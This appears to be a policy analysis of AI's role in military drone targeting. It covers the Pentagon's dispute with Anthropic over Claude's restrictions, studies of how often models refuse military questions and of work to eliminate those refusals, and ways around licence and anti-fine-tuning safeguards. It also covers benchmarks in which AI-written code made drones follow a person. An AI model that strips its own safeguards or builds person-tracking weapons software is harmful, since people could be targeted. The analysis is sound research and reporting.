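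In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On 24 February he demanded that Anthropic accept such a term within three days, and Anthropic refused on 26 February. On 3 March, Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in the department's systems posed a significant supply chain risk. Three days later, the department's chief information officer ordered Claude's removal within 180 days. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes these dates from the later court opinion.

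Anthropic argued in part that AI was not yet reliable enough for safe use in autonomous weapons, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The Pentagon argued that a supplier's restrictions could make a military operation fail, and that the government should decide which lawful uses to pursue.

Hegseth had designated the company a risk under two laws, and the courts have reached opposite results. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one designation as "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). She also blocked the wider federal ban and the order that stopped military contractors from doing business with Anthropic. Her ruling left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude (the newsletter Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*).

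On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation, two to one. The majority found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic rejected a contract term, not because of its views on AI regulation. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, read the law as covering suppliers that might sabotage a product or extract data from it, and said its history concerned hostile states, not a contractor openly enforcing its own terms. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, wrote in November that the court would probably agree to do so, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

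In its majority opinion, the appeals court noted that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing tasks government users requested, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*. The article doesn't describe the tasks, so this isn't evidence about drones. But it shows that restrictions on a hosted model can affect even a powerful customer with a contract.

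The Pentagon then switched suppliers, and by September its chief technology officer said it had moved about 90% of its classified AI work off Anthropic's models. Anthropic's refusal kept its own model out of uses it objected to, but whether the Pentagon could use other AI for them depended on the terms that other companies accepted.

Constantin reports that a presidential memorandum in June required suppliers to get the government's approval before disabling, degrading or modifying a model that the armed forces rely on. If the government enforces that rule, a company that discovers misuse may no longer be free to close the account.

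### OpenAI's agreement and its red lines

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon on 27 February, the deadline Hegseth had given Anthropic. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), which uses the Trump administration's name for the Pentagon, sets out three red lines: no use of its technology for mass domestic surveillance, for directing autonomous weapons systems, or for high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores.

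The contract wording that OpenAI published prohibits less than the red line on weapons. It permits "all lawful purposes" and rules out independently directing autonomous weapons only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons does not require a person to approve each shot. OpenAI says the contract refers to laws and policies as they stood at the time, so a later change would not loosen its terms, but this does not add any requirement missing from the 2023 directive.

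OpenAI relies more on how it supplies the model. It runs the model only in the cloud, and argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on an edge device. It also keeps control of the safeguards, uses classifiers to check for violations, and involves its own security-cleared staff.

That argument is strong for a small drone flying through jamming, but weaker for the command software CSIS describes, which could run in a data centre and assign targets to many drones at once. A drone with a working radio link could also receive instructions from a cloud model. Cloud-only deployment therefore makes some autonomous weapons impractical, but OpenAI has to detect and stop the others through monitoring.

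OpenAI has since adopted its Principles for National Security Partnerships, which say that targeting uses are "not categorically disallowed". The company requires human judgment over the use of force, but not a human decision on every action by the system. People must make informed decisions about the type of target, the area, the duration and other limits. Under these principles, OpenAI might approve software for a drone that attacks any tank it finds in a marked area for one hour. That drone would be an autonomous weapon under the Pentagon's definition, so such an approval would be hard to reconcile with the red line announced in February.

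Outsiders can do little to check how OpenAI applies these limits. In March, The Intercept (2026) objected that the company had released only fragments of its contract. In September, Biddle (2026) reported in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* that a contract document called for a tool with "minimal refusal rates". The Intercept obtained the document through a freedom of information lawsuit.

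OpenAI says that the document was an early draft, that it rejected the phrase, and that the signed agreement doesn't contain it. The Pentagon says the phrase is in no current contract. But 凤凰网's *美国防部被曝要求OpenAI提供特别版AI，对军事指令“拒绝率最低”* (2026), a Chinese account of the same reporting, notes that The Intercept had asked only for final contracts. A government lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed version, then withdrew that confirmation a few hours later. The document is good evidence that the Pentagon wanted fewer refusals, but it doesn't show whether OpenAI ever agreed to provide them.

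### Did OpenAI's open-weight release make the limits avoidable?

In August 2025, before it announced its red lines, OpenAI published the weights of two language models, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b. Anyone can run these models without an OpenAI account, including on edge devices, so the company's cloud-only rule, classifiers and staff have no effect on their use.

In *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, Grogan (2026) makes the general argument that a government holding a model's weights can use the model on its own terms, and no supplier can withdraw it by changing a policy. Grogan also says open-weight models have reached frontier performance, which would leave a government with little need for hosted ones.

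There is some evidence that military developers have used this freedom. *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (2026) describes work on a version of gpt-oss-20b tuned for military tasks. OpenAI's refusal to supply models for edge devices cannot prevent such work, and only the licence could formally restrict it.

The argument is weaker when applied to drone targeting. The gpt-oss models handle only text, so they can't find a vehicle in a video frame. A drone maker could use them to write code or process written orders, but would still need a detector or vision-language model to recognise objects. Other developers already offered such models, so OpenAI's release added little to that part of the system.

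Grogan's claim about performance is also doubtful. The Pentagon's long fight over access to Claude suggests that it did not consider the free models of early 2026 a full substitute. OpenAI's release of gpt-oss lets users avoid the company's limits on tasks that gpt-oss can do well enough, but not on tasks that need OpenAI's best hosted models.

### How often models refuse military questions

Published tests give some support to the Pentagon's complaint about refusals, but the results depend heavily on the questions. *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* tested 31 public models and 3 military ones with questions written by veterans of the US Army and special forces. Rates of outright refusal were as high as 98.2%, and rates of softer deflection ranged from 0% to 21.3%.

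The 98.2% figure is a maximum, so it doesn't show how a typical model behaves. According to the paper, refusals are especially common for questions about violence, terrorism and military technology, so a test with many such questions will produce a high refusal rate. Whether a question is legitimate also depends on who asks it, and the model usually doesn't have that information.

EdgeRunner AI also has a commercial interest in the 98% refusal rate, because the paper recommends closed models built specifically for military work and the company sells such models. According to Defense One (2026), EdgeRunner trains its models in the cloud but designs them to run without an internet connection. BriefGlance's *Space Force Taps EdgeRunner for Specialized, On-Device Military AI* presents the refusal rate as a reason to buy them. The contract it announces is for software to help with the Space Force's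 purchasing, which has little to do with the violent subjects that models most often refuse to discuss.

*ARMOR 2025* (2026) tested 20 models on questions about military doctrine and found almost no refusals. The highest refusal rate was 1.7%, or 9 of a little over 500 questions. The best models answered 95.4% correctly. The few refusals tended to concern serious matters, such as when troops may open fire or how they must treat detainees. Refusing such questions could deprive a soldier of correct legal advice.

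These results are compatible because a question about the rules for using force is easier to recognise as legitimate than a question about how to use it. Neither study measured requests to build a drone's targeting software or find people in its video. Vals AI tested the latter, and most models complied. The same model could therefore fail to answer a soldier's written question about explosives and still help a stranger find people in a photograph.

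### Trusted access or continued restrictions

GovAI suggests that frontier developers consider trusted access programmes, which would let vetted defence firms use coding tools with fewer safeguards to build autonomy software. Other customers would keep the ordinary restrictions. GovAI also suggests that developers make models that can run on limited hardware to sell to the military, and that they watch for adversaries using coding agents to develop drones.

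GovAI argues that the current restrictions on American hosted models hurt American drone developers. Developers who turn to open-weight models instead may have to choose between weaker American models and Chinese models that could contain serious vulnerabilities. The restrictions also do nothing to stop a rival from using open-weight models. GovAI accepts that faster development of autonomous drones raises valid safety concerns, but asks companies to weigh them against these drawbacks.

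Anthropic's verification programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences are a precedent for vetting users. Vetting gives the provider information about the user that a single request may not contain, which addresses a weakness of refusals. A vetted firm could get help with a tracking program, while an anonymous customer with the same stated military purpose could not.

The first argument for keeping restrictions is reliability. GovAI itself expects armed forces to field systems that are not yet robust, and better coding tools could speed up development without making the systems' decisions safe. Vetting a firm also gives little assurance about where its software will end up, since the firm might sell it abroad or an enemy might recover it from a crashed drone.

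Trusted access could also be difficult to reverse. A company might plan to end its programme if a partner misused the tools, but the June memorandum could prevent it from withdrawing a model that troops depended on. The appeals court's ruling adds to that risk because it lets the Pentagon treat a supplier's restrictions as a threat to national security.

GovAI's proposal for coding tools is easier to defend than its proposal for onboard models. The provider of a hosted coding tool can see what a firm asks for, limit its help to agreed projects, and refuse new requests if the government allows it. A frontier developer that supplies a model for use on drones gives up those controls, and GovAI notes that companies may be unwilling to supply one because someone could steal the weights in a combat zone.

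## Licences and technical safeguards on downloadable models

After a developer publishes a model's weights, it can't see who uses them, close an account or take the model back. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) call release one-directional because a developer can release a closed model later but can't reverse a release. The framework is a joint project of Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese AI developer.

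The developer can still attach a licence to the model, or change it before release so that some uses fail. Hosting sites and governments can add their own rules. All of these controls are hardest to apply to a user who already has a copy, runs it offline and doesn't intend to follow the rules.

### Can Ultralytics end a licence for misuse?

Ultralytics' *Responsible Use Policy* covers all of the company's models, including the free downloads. It bans surveillance for repression or "unlawful targeting", surveillance without consent, and any use that breaks the law. It doesn't ban military applications, but it requires review and approval before the company signs a contract for them. People who download the free models don't sign such a contract, so nothing prompts Ultralytics to review their plans.

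The free version is licensed under the Free Software Foundation's *GNU Affero General Public License version 3* (2007), or AGPL, which lets anyone run, copy and change a program. Anyone who distributes the program, or lets others use a modified version over a network, must make the source code available to the people who receive or use it.

Ultralytics claims a right to terminate the AGPL licence of anyone who violates its policy, but the licence gives little support for this. Section 2 affirms an "unlimited permission to run the unmodified Program" and makes the user's rights irrevocable as long as the user meets its conditions. It also lets people make and run modified versions that they keep to themselves. A user's rights end if they copy or modify the program in a way the licence doesn't allow, for instance by selling a modified version and refusing to supply the source code. Using the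 program to find targets breaks none of those conditions.

Section 10 also forbids "further restrictions" on the rights the licence grants. Kühn (2026), in *AGPLv3§7¶4 Empowers Users to Thwart Badgeware*, explains that this ban applies to people who pass the program on. A company that owns the whole copyright doesn't need a licence to its own program, so it could attach a contradictory condition from the start. Under Section 7, if a program comes with a notice that puts it under the AGPL and adds a further restriction, the user may remove the restriction.

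Kühn helped draft another section of the AGPL and was an expert witness for the defendant in the best-known dispute over this clause, which involved the database company Neo4j. He calls the lower court's decision "highly problematic", but the case ended without a ruling from an appeals court, so a judge could still disagree with him in a case involving Ultralytics.

The company's own contract is a bigger obstacle. Under Ultralytics' *Terms of Service & User Agreement*, the model licence prevails if it conflicts with the Terms, and the Terms prevail over the policy. The Terms also disclaim any intention to restrict rights under open-source licences. The AGPL's unlimited permission to run a program is hard to reconcile with a list of banned purposes, although Ultralytics could argue that there is no conflict because the AGPL doesn't mention weapons.

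Ultralytics might do better to sue for breach of the Terms as a separate contract, at least against someone who had agreed to them. But someone who got the file from a colleague may never have seen the Terms, and the AGPL lets people run a copy without accepting even the AGPL itself.

A weapons maker could also easily break the AGPL by withholding source code. Delivering a drone with the program on board passes on a copy, so the maker would have to offer its customer the source code, which companies that encrypt their software may not want to do. If the maker withheld it, Ultralytics could treat the licence as terminated, though because of the secrecy and not the targeting. A first offender who supplies the code within 30 days of a notice gets the licence back.

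Terminating a licence doesn't delete copies of a model that have already been downloaded. Ultralytics lists Russia among the places where it doesn't sell, yet Ukrainians who examined the Russian V2U drone reportedly found a version of the company's YOLOv5 model in it. Ultralytics screens only commercial customers against that list. It relies on free users to declare that they are not in a sanctioned region, and on people to report misuse.

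### Meta's military clauses

Meta has placed more direct limits on how several of its open-weight models may be used. The *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* covers language models that also accept images. The *SAM License* (2025) covers models that outline objects in pictures and video, and the *DINOv3 License* (2025) covers a model that turns images into general-purpose features for other software to use. Of these models, SAM is the closest to a targeting function. It can find and follow every object that matches a short phrase, according to the download page for *SAM 3.1*.

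| Model | Military terms | What the terms leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 | Bans use for activities that risk death or injury, and lists military use, warfare and weapon development among them | Meta considers requests for banned uses case by case |
| SAM 3 and DINOv3 | Bans activities under US arms-export rules, and end uses that trade controls prohibit, "including those related to military or warfare purposes" | Whether the ban covers military uses that trade controls allow |
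| Muse Glimmer | None | Any purpose the law allows |

The SAM and DINOv3 licences contain the same clause on military use, and its grammar is ambiguous. If "those" refers to end uses that trade controls already prohibit, the clause adds little to existing law. It would exclude a Russian manufacturer but might not exclude a Ukrainian one. If Meta meant to ban every military use, the clause would exclude both. The ban on activities under the US arms-export rules (ITAR) is clearer. Those rules cover much of the American defence industry, so the licences most clearly exclude American arms companies.

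Meta's newest open model has no such clause. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) describes a model with 30 billion parameters, released in August, that can draw boxes around objects the user names. Meta's *Muse Glimmer Model Card* (2026) lists its licence as Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that doesn't restrict what the model is used for. Futurum Group's *Meta Reopens Its Models* notes that Meta has dropped the acceptable use annex, and suggests that it did so to attract companies that won't build a product on a licence with conditions. Compressed to 4 bits per parameter, the model takes up 15 GB, which is too much for most small drones but not for a larger one with a 128 GB computer.

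A military clause is difficult to enforce. If Meta ends a SAM licence, the user must delete the model, but only the user can do that. Meta asks people to log in, share their contact details and accept its conditions before they download SAM 3.1, but copies of such models also circulate elsewhere. The page *SAM 3 (Segment Anything with Concepts) checkpoint (mirror)* repeats the military clause for people who use its copy, but a mirror site can do no more than that to stop someone from ignoring it.

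Meta also can't watch for violations because, as its *Troubleshooting & FAQ* acknowledges, it has no access to what users put into a downloaded Llama model or get out of it. Even where developers could check, they have disclosed little about how they do so. Stanford CRFM's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) found that only three of ten leading developers explained how they enforced their policies.

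The best-known licence violation came to light because the users described their work in a public paper in June 2024. That November, Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some from institutes under the army's Academy of Military Science, had built a military chatbot called ChatBIT on an early Llama model. Meta responded that any use of its models by the Chinese army was unauthorised and against its policy. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites the case as a sign that licence terms are hard to enforce.

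The Chinese researchers behind ChatBIT used Llama without Meta's permission and made no effort to hide it, which shows how little the licence's clause against military use achieved against such people. ChatBIT answered questions in text, so the case isn't evidence about drones, and a research paper doesn't show that any military unit used the tool. A few days after the case was reported, Meta announced that American government agencies and defence contractors could use Llama.

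### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

A restriction inside the model doesn't depend on the user's consent. Developers can filter dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it. They can also train the model to refuse certain requests, but this leaves the knowledge in the model. Someone who overcomes the refusals of a model trained on filtered data still has to supply the missing knowledge.

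Filtering training data is difficult when the dangerous material also teaches something useful. Breaking into software, for instance, requires much of the same knowledge as writing and repairing it. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) say it is still an open question how well filtering can limit abilities closely tied to useful ones, as hacking is to cyber defence.

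Filtering training data has had clearer success in biology. Casper and colleagues report that it can greatly reduce what a model knows about biological threats, and that the effect seems to last best when developers remove a whole area of science or engineering. Results depend on the method, and one attempt with OpenAI's gpt-oss was ineffective. One filter used less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model, but it discarded many harmless documents. Even a model that has learned nothing about a subject can answer questions about it if someone gives it a textbook.

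Filtering training data is even less suited to preventing drone targeting than to preventing hacking. A developer would have to remove the pictures that teach a model to recognise people and vehicles, which are ordinary content in civilian vision data. All ten classes in the VisDrone dataset are people or vehicles. A detector trained without such pictures could not count traffic or find a missing hiker.

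Removing only pictures of military equipment from the training data would preserve a model's civilian uses but do little to prevent military ones. Standard YOLO models are trained on the COCO dataset, which has no label for tanks, yet developers reportedly turned one of them into the detector for the V2U drone.

Filtering might do more in a large vision-language model, where it could remove specialist knowledge such as how to tell one type of radar from another. Someone could still restore that knowledge by fine-tuning, but would need labelled pictures of the equipment.

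### Training a model to resist fine-tuning

Since fine-tuning can restore what a developer removed, some researchers try to make the fine-tuning itself fail. Deng, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *SOPHON*, call this non-fine-tunable learning. They want a published model to stay good at its original task and remain bad at a forbidden one, even after someone has trained it further. Simplified, the quantity that their training process reduces is:

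−(error on the forbidden task after fine-tuning) + μ × (error on the original task)

Because of the minus sign, training raises the error a misuser would still face after fine-tuning the model. The second term keeps the model useful, and μ sets its weight relative to the first.

No formula gives the error after fine-tuning, so Deng and colleagues estimate it by simulating misuse. Their software copies the model, fine-tunes the copy on the forbidden task for up to 50 steps, and records the error after each one. It repeats this with different settings, because the researchers can't know which ones a real misuser would choose. It then adjusts the original model to increase the error in these simulated attempts, and follows this with ordinary training on the permitted task. The two phases alternate hundreds of times. The idea comes from meta-learning, which normally prepares a model to learn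 new tasks quickly, but here the aim is to make the forbidden task harder to learn.

Deng and colleagues also had to change how the software measures error. Classifiers usually learn by reducing −log(p), where p is the probability that the model gives to the correct answer. Increasing −log(p) instead is unstable, because the corrections get larger as the model gets worse. They therefore reduce −log(1 − p), which also pushes p towards zero, but with corrections that shrink as p falls.

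The researchers' main test used an image classifier that could recognise ten simple kinds of object. They tried to stop anyone from adapting it to CIFAR-10, a public collection of very small pictures of animals and vehicles. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 after 20 passes through the training pictures. Random guessing would score 10%.

| Starting point | Accuracy on the forbidden task |
|---|---|
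| Ordinary pre-trained model | 84.8% |
| Untrained model | 62.7% |
| Model protected by SOPHON | 15.2% |

The protection reduced accuracy on the original task only slightly, from 99.6% to 96.2%. It also worked on other model designs, and fine-tuning raised accuracy on the forbidden task to at most 18.0%. With an earlier type of protection, which made the model bad at the forbidden task but was not designed to withstand fine-tuning, that accuracy reached 84.4%.

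These results are impressive for small pictures and ten classes, but they don't cover object detectors, which also have to locate each object. *Patronus* (2025), a later project on text-to-image models, describes existing research like this as focused on simple classification and not easily applied to larger, more complicated systems. Deng and colleagues did also test a small image generator. Safeguards against fine-tuning have generally not lasted once independent testers tried to remove them.

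Even a safeguard that perfectly stopped a model from learning a forbidden task would be hard to apply to detectors. The developer has to define the task with example pictures, and the pictures don't show what someone wants the bounding boxes for. In the CIFAR-10 test, for example, a model that can't learn the dataset also can't learn to recognise ordinary cars and trucks.

The other problem, as Deng and colleagues acknowledge, is that a misuser who finds the protected model useless can train a new one from scratch. In their test, that still gave 62.7%. Training a frontier language model from scratch would be very expensive, so a safeguard that removed the head start would be valuable. But a small detector has a few million parameters and learns from public pictures, so training another is cheap. It usually isn't necessary, because unprotected detectors from earlier years are still available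 and work well.

Casper and colleagues also discuss ways to release a model without giving users full control of it, such as keeping some of its layers on the developer's server or locking it to approved chips. With the first, a drone's model would stop working when the radio link failed. The second requires special hardware. Users could not run the whole model independently in either case, so Casper and colleagues don't count these as open-weight releases in the usual sense.

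### Withdrawal and takedown

In February 2020 Joseph Redmon, who led the work on the original YOLO, announced that he had stopped doing computer vision research. He said he had loved the work but could no longer ignore its military applications and its effects on privacy. This was about as strong a step as an individual researcher can take, but it did not slow YOLO's development much. Other researchers released YOLOv4 that April, and Ultralytics released YOLOv5 later that year. They didn't need Redmon's help because his papers and code were public. If many researchers had left together, the effect might have been larger, but later models could still have built on his published design.

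Sites that host models can remove them, which works best when a model's name or description states a banned purpose. Casper and colleagues note that platforms such as Hugging Face, the largest of these sites, can struggle to identify and remove models that violate their content policies. Özcan and colleagues counted more than 200,000 text-generation models alone on Hugging Face in 2025. Moderators have even less evidence for judging a detector fine-tuned on trucks, because nothing in the file shows whether it is meant for counting traffic or for use in a weapon.

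Removing a model makes it harder for new users to find, which may be enough to stop someone who was only curious, but it doesn't affect existing copies. Ultralytics reports more than 250 million downloads of its models. Many of these are probably repeat downloads by the same users, but there is no realistic way to get the copies back.

Tse and colleagues argue that developers of open-weight models should set stricter limits on dangerous abilities before release, because they lose control of the models afterwards. Their framework covers only general-purpose models close to the frontier, and the dangers it lists are hacking, biological threats, large-scale manipulation and loss of control over AI. It therefore does not cover a small detector, which is not that kind of model and does not pose those dangers.

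### Export rules and the EU AI Act

The US Export Administration Regulations do not cover most published software, meaning software that its owner has made available to the public without restrictions on passing it on. An American company that would need a licence to sell a product to a Russian arms maker can therefore put a free detector online for anyone to download.

The US government first tried to control model weights in January 2025, with a rule that would have required licences to export the weights of the most capable closed models. The rule left out open-weight models. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule. An American firm that adapts a public model for a foreign army may still need a licence for that service.

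The exemption also has a practical reason, besides free speech and open research. Customs officers can sometimes stop a shipment of edge computers, but not a file that anyone can download. A ban on publishing new detectors would mainly affect future models, and current ones are already good enough to be used in weapons.

The European Union's AI Act doesn't cover military drones. Article 2(3) excludes AI systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether the user is an army or a private company. The Act still covers products sold for both civilian and military purposes, so a drone maker might have to meet its rules for the civilian version of a tracking program but not for the version on a weapon.

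Ultralytics' documents make the EU AI Act look more relevant to weapons than it is. The responsible use policy matches military applications with the Act's "high-risk" category, although the Act does not apply to purely military systems at all. The policy states that this comparison is for information only. The company's Terms make whoever deploys a model solely responsible for meeting a deployer's duties under the Act, but an army that uses the model only in weapons has no such duties.

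### Who follows the rules

Licences have much more effect on companies that sell products openly. Ultralytics tells businesses that they need a paid licence to use YOLO in hardware, edge devices or private internal tools without publishing their whole project. The claim about internal tools goes further than the AGPL's text, which lets people run private versions without conditions, but many companies would rather pay than test the point in court. Others avoid AGPL software entirely. Martech Zone quotes an internal Google policy that such code "MUST NOT be used at Google".

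A defence contractor that wants the paid licence has to deal with Ultralytics directly. The company records what customers intend to do, checks who and where they are, and reviews military projects before it signs. It can refuse a licence at that point, and a contractor with a reputation and assets to protect is unlikely to use the model without one. These checks can also exclude people they weren't meant to stop. Ultralytics's list of excluded regions includes all of Zaporizhzhia and Kherson, even the parts that Ukraine controls.

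If Ultralytics refused to license its detector, the contractor could still build the product with one that has a more permissive licence. But the refusal would delay the contractor and let Ultralytics keep its work out of a project it objected to.

Armed forces can use their position as customers to put some pressure on suppliers. For example, a defence ministry could require them to list the models in a product and prove that they have the right to use them. Casper and colleagues describe methods that can sometimes identify which model another was derived from using only the weights, so the ministry would not have to rely entirely on the supplier's word. If investigators can read the model file on a drone recovered from the battlefield, they could use the same methods to find out which free model its makers started with.

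## What a frontier model can add to the engineering work

A free detector recognises the kinds of object in its training pictures, and works best on images that resemble them. Anyone who wants to use it on a particular drone has to collect pictures of the right objects from the right height, write software that connects the detector to the camera and the controls, test the result, and update it as conditions change. A charity counting seals from the air and an army both have to do this work. A frontier model can help with much of it, and how much that matters depends on what people could do without the model.

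### Battlefield data

Useful training images are hard to get and can go out of date quickly, as Ukraine found in 2022. According to CSIS, the team that became Avengers collected footage from fixed cameras along main roads, labelled it, and trained models to recognise Russian vehicles. When Russian forces withdrew from northern Ukraine, their equipment stopped moving freely along such roads, and the models lost much of their value. The team turned to drone footage, which needed new labels because it showed vehicles at different angles, sizes and resolutions.

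The Defence Ministry had too few people to do the labelling, so volunteers and private companies helped. Avengers gave them common rules on matters such as resolution and season to keep the labels consistent. The team calls the result a "universal military data set". A vetted drone maker can request footage that matches its camera and flying height, and train a model on it inside the ministry's protected system.

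Ukraine gave many more companies access to combat data during 2026. In January, *Ukraine feeds sensitive military data to Palantir AI for training* (Gosselin-Malo, 2026) described the Dataroom, a secure environment where Ukrainian defence companies can train and check their algorithms. In March, the defence minister offered Ukrainian and allied firms millions of drone videos for training, though they could not take the videos away, according to the drone news site DroneXL. By June, more than 100 Ukrainian companies had access through the Dataroom, according to UNN's *Понад 100 українських компаній отримали доступ до бойових даних для навчання ШІ*.

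Britain became the first foreign partner with access to the Avengers platform under an agreement signed on 24 August. The platform's images include tanks, artillery, air defence systems, infantry and drones (Antoniuk, *Ukraine to give Britain access to battlefield data to train AI*, 2026). A month later, Ukraine gave up to 12 British companies access to 5 million frames, again without letting the data leave its system (Mukhina, *Ukraine is opening access to 5 million frames of real combat*, 2026).

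Footage has also reached a dataset outside the ministry's platform. *Ukraine War Videos Become Training Ground for Military AI* (Zavadska, 2026) reported in June that a military training dataset for NATO and Ukrainian users had gained more than 500,000 hours of drone video from the war. *'Half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage' to be used* (Hale, 2026) reports that the company Enabled Intelligence is set to train drone AI with it.

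Watching 500,000 hours of video would take 250 people a full year, at 2,000 hours each. Five million frames is about 490 times the number of still pictures in the public VisDrone dataset, but it would make only about 46 hours of video at 30 frames a second. The smaller collection isn't necessarily less useful, because one minute of video over an empty field contains 1,800 nearly identical pictures, while a single well-chosen frame can show a vehicle missing from the model's training data.

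Ukraine decides who may train on its footage, which gives it a control over targeting technology that doesn't depend on AI companies. The control is incomplete because developers also gather pictures from their own missions and, like ZIR System, from open sources. A frontier model can help them sort and label their pictures, but it can't supply recent footage of a new vehicle.

The same problem affects updates. CSIS describes Zvook, a Ukrainian network of microphones that identifies aircraft and drones by their sound. When a new type of drone appears, the team needs about a week to collect enough recordings to train its model, and then updates all the sensors remotely. Faster programming, whether by a person or an AI, would do little to shorten that week because the team spends it collecting recordings.

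### Fitting a module to a new drone

According to CSIS, ZIR's module needs several weeks to a month of work for each new type of drone. The company has ready-made settings for common sizes of quadcopter but still adjusts each new model by hand. It leaves some of the physical design of winged drones to their manufacturers. The estimate comes from one company, and CSIS doesn't say how much of the time goes into software.

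That proportion limits how much a coding model can help:

total time = physical work + (software work / speed-up)

If the job takes four weeks and half of it is software, a model that makes the software work ten times faster cuts the total to 2.2 weeks. Even if the software took no time, the job would still take two weeks. Speed-ups measured in coding experiments therefore overstate how much sooner a finished drone would be ready.

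The number of designs matters too. A factory that makes 10,000 identical drones does this work once, so saving two weeks changes little. A company that supplies modules to dozens of manufacturers, each of which keeps changing its drones, could save that time repeatedly.

### Writing and debugging software

A coding agent is a model that can write a program, run it, read the error messages and try again. This is useful in robotics because people often spend much of their time working out how to exchange data with an unfamiliar device whose instructions may be incomplete or wrong. The free alternatives are published programs, manuals, online forums and open-weight coding models.

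Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) compared two teams working with a four-legged robot, one that could use Claude and one that had only the internet and its own knowledge. In August 2025 the company randomly assigned eight of its researchers and engineers, none of them robotics experts, to the teams. Each team had one day to make the robot fetch a beach ball, first with the manufacturer's controller, then with a control program the team had written, and finally with no human control.

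The team with Claude completed seven of eight tasks and the other team completed six. On the tasks that both completed, the Claude team took about half as long. Its greatest advantage was connecting to the robot and its sensors. The other team believed some incorrect claims online, discarded the easiest way to connect, and eventually needed a hint from the organisers. Once connected, the other team wrote its control program faster than the Claude team, though the result was harder to use. Neither team got the robot to fetch the ball by itself.

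*Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, June 2026) reports a second test, in which a newer model, Claude Opus 4.7, did the programming alone. A researcher plugged a laptop into the robot, entered the first instruction and approved the model's commands. The table gives the times for the four tasks that both human teams and the model completed.

| Who did the work | Time for four tasks | Total lines of code |
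|---|---|---|
| Team without Claude | 361 minutes | 1,136 |
| Team with Claude Opus 4.1 | 181 minutes | 10,309 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 alone, in three trials | 9 minutes 35 seconds | 1,045 |

The model still couldn't fetch the ball. It moved the robot into position behind the ball but controlled the push badly. A researcher with more robotics experience than the original volunteers wrote a program that worked, so the model lacked some of the expert's skill.

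The result for the model alone is striking, but the first experiment is weak evidence about how much AI helps people. Its eight participants were split into only one team per condition, so even if Claude had made no difference, the team using it would have had an even chance of being faster. The participants also used Claude every day at work. Anthropic acknowledges that working without it may have disoriented the other team, and that people less familiar with AI would probably show a smaller difference.

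Project Fetch is also limited as evidence about weapons. The robot was a finished product, and nobody was jamming its signals or hiding the ball. The comparison team had no AI, whereas a drone developer without a frontier model could use an open-weight model some months behind it. The experiment therefore measured the value of AI assistance, but the marginal risk of a frontier model depends on how much better it is than the open-weight model.

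In *Robot builds a robot's brain* (2025), Burke, an electrical engineer at the University of California, Irvine, had AI models write all the code for a drone control station. The station shows a drone on a map and lets a pilot send it to chosen points. The software worked in flight on a real drone and took about two weeks of human time. Three generations of students in Burke's group had worked on earlier, human-written versions.

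The work went less smoothly than that comparison suggests. Burke abandoned the first attempt after about 16 hours because the conversations had become too long for the model. The next stage, with a model that could handle five times as much text, took about 30 hours, much of it spent pasting in error messages and asking for corrections. According to Red Hot Cyber's *A step toward autonomous warfare*, the models struggled once the program exceeded about 10,000 lines. These models were from 2025, and the second Fetch test suggests that newer ones make fewer such mistakes.

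Burke had led the earlier projects and so already knew what a control station should do and how to test one. Nobody without that experience attempted the same task. Established programs also offered the basic functions, so someone who only wanted to control a drone from a map didn't need an AI to write a new program. The project didn't include the flight software that keeps the drone level or any image recognition, so it isn't evidence about targeting.

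Drone-Bench, by Andon Labs, is the test closest to targeting. Models had to write software for a small drone to find and follow a chosen person in an office, according to Anthropic's *Project Pilot*. Andon Labs split the job into five parts: mapping the office, working out the drone's position, flying between rooms, detecting the person and following them. A model passed a part if its software did at least as well as a version the company's staff had written with the help of coding agents.

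Andon Labs tested 15 models from three developers. The best, Claude Fable 5, passed four parts in its best runs but only three on average. When Anthropic and Andon Labs tried its software on a real drone, it followed a person more closely than the staff's version did. It also flew the drone into a wall that its map, the one part the model hadn't passed, showed as a doorway.

The models wrote software in advance instead of giving the drone one command at a time. Andon Labs explained in a forum discussion that with single commands, the drone was too slow to follow anyone and the models steered badly. Software written in advance also keeps working if the provider later closes the account.

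Drone-Bench tested slow flight in one office with a few people, and included no outdoor tests in crowds. Anthropic says that judging operational ability would require more realistic experiments, and that methods already exist for each of the five parts. The models did best at detection and following, for which free software is plentiful. They contributed mainly by choosing suitable methods, adapting them and making them work together. OODA Loop's *AI wrote the code to make a $100 drone stalk a person* describes a similar demonstration in a house, using software written by publicly available models, so neither the drone nor access to a model has to be expensive.

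Holder, an aerospace engineer, created a benchmark with almost the same name, DroneBench, on his own. Its four tasks run entirely in software. Models have to learn how an unknown system responds to commands, estimate a drone's position from patchy measurements, fly a simulated drone to a set point, and train a vision model to follow arrows. Claude Opus 4.6 scored about 60%, compared with about 20% for Claude three months earlier.

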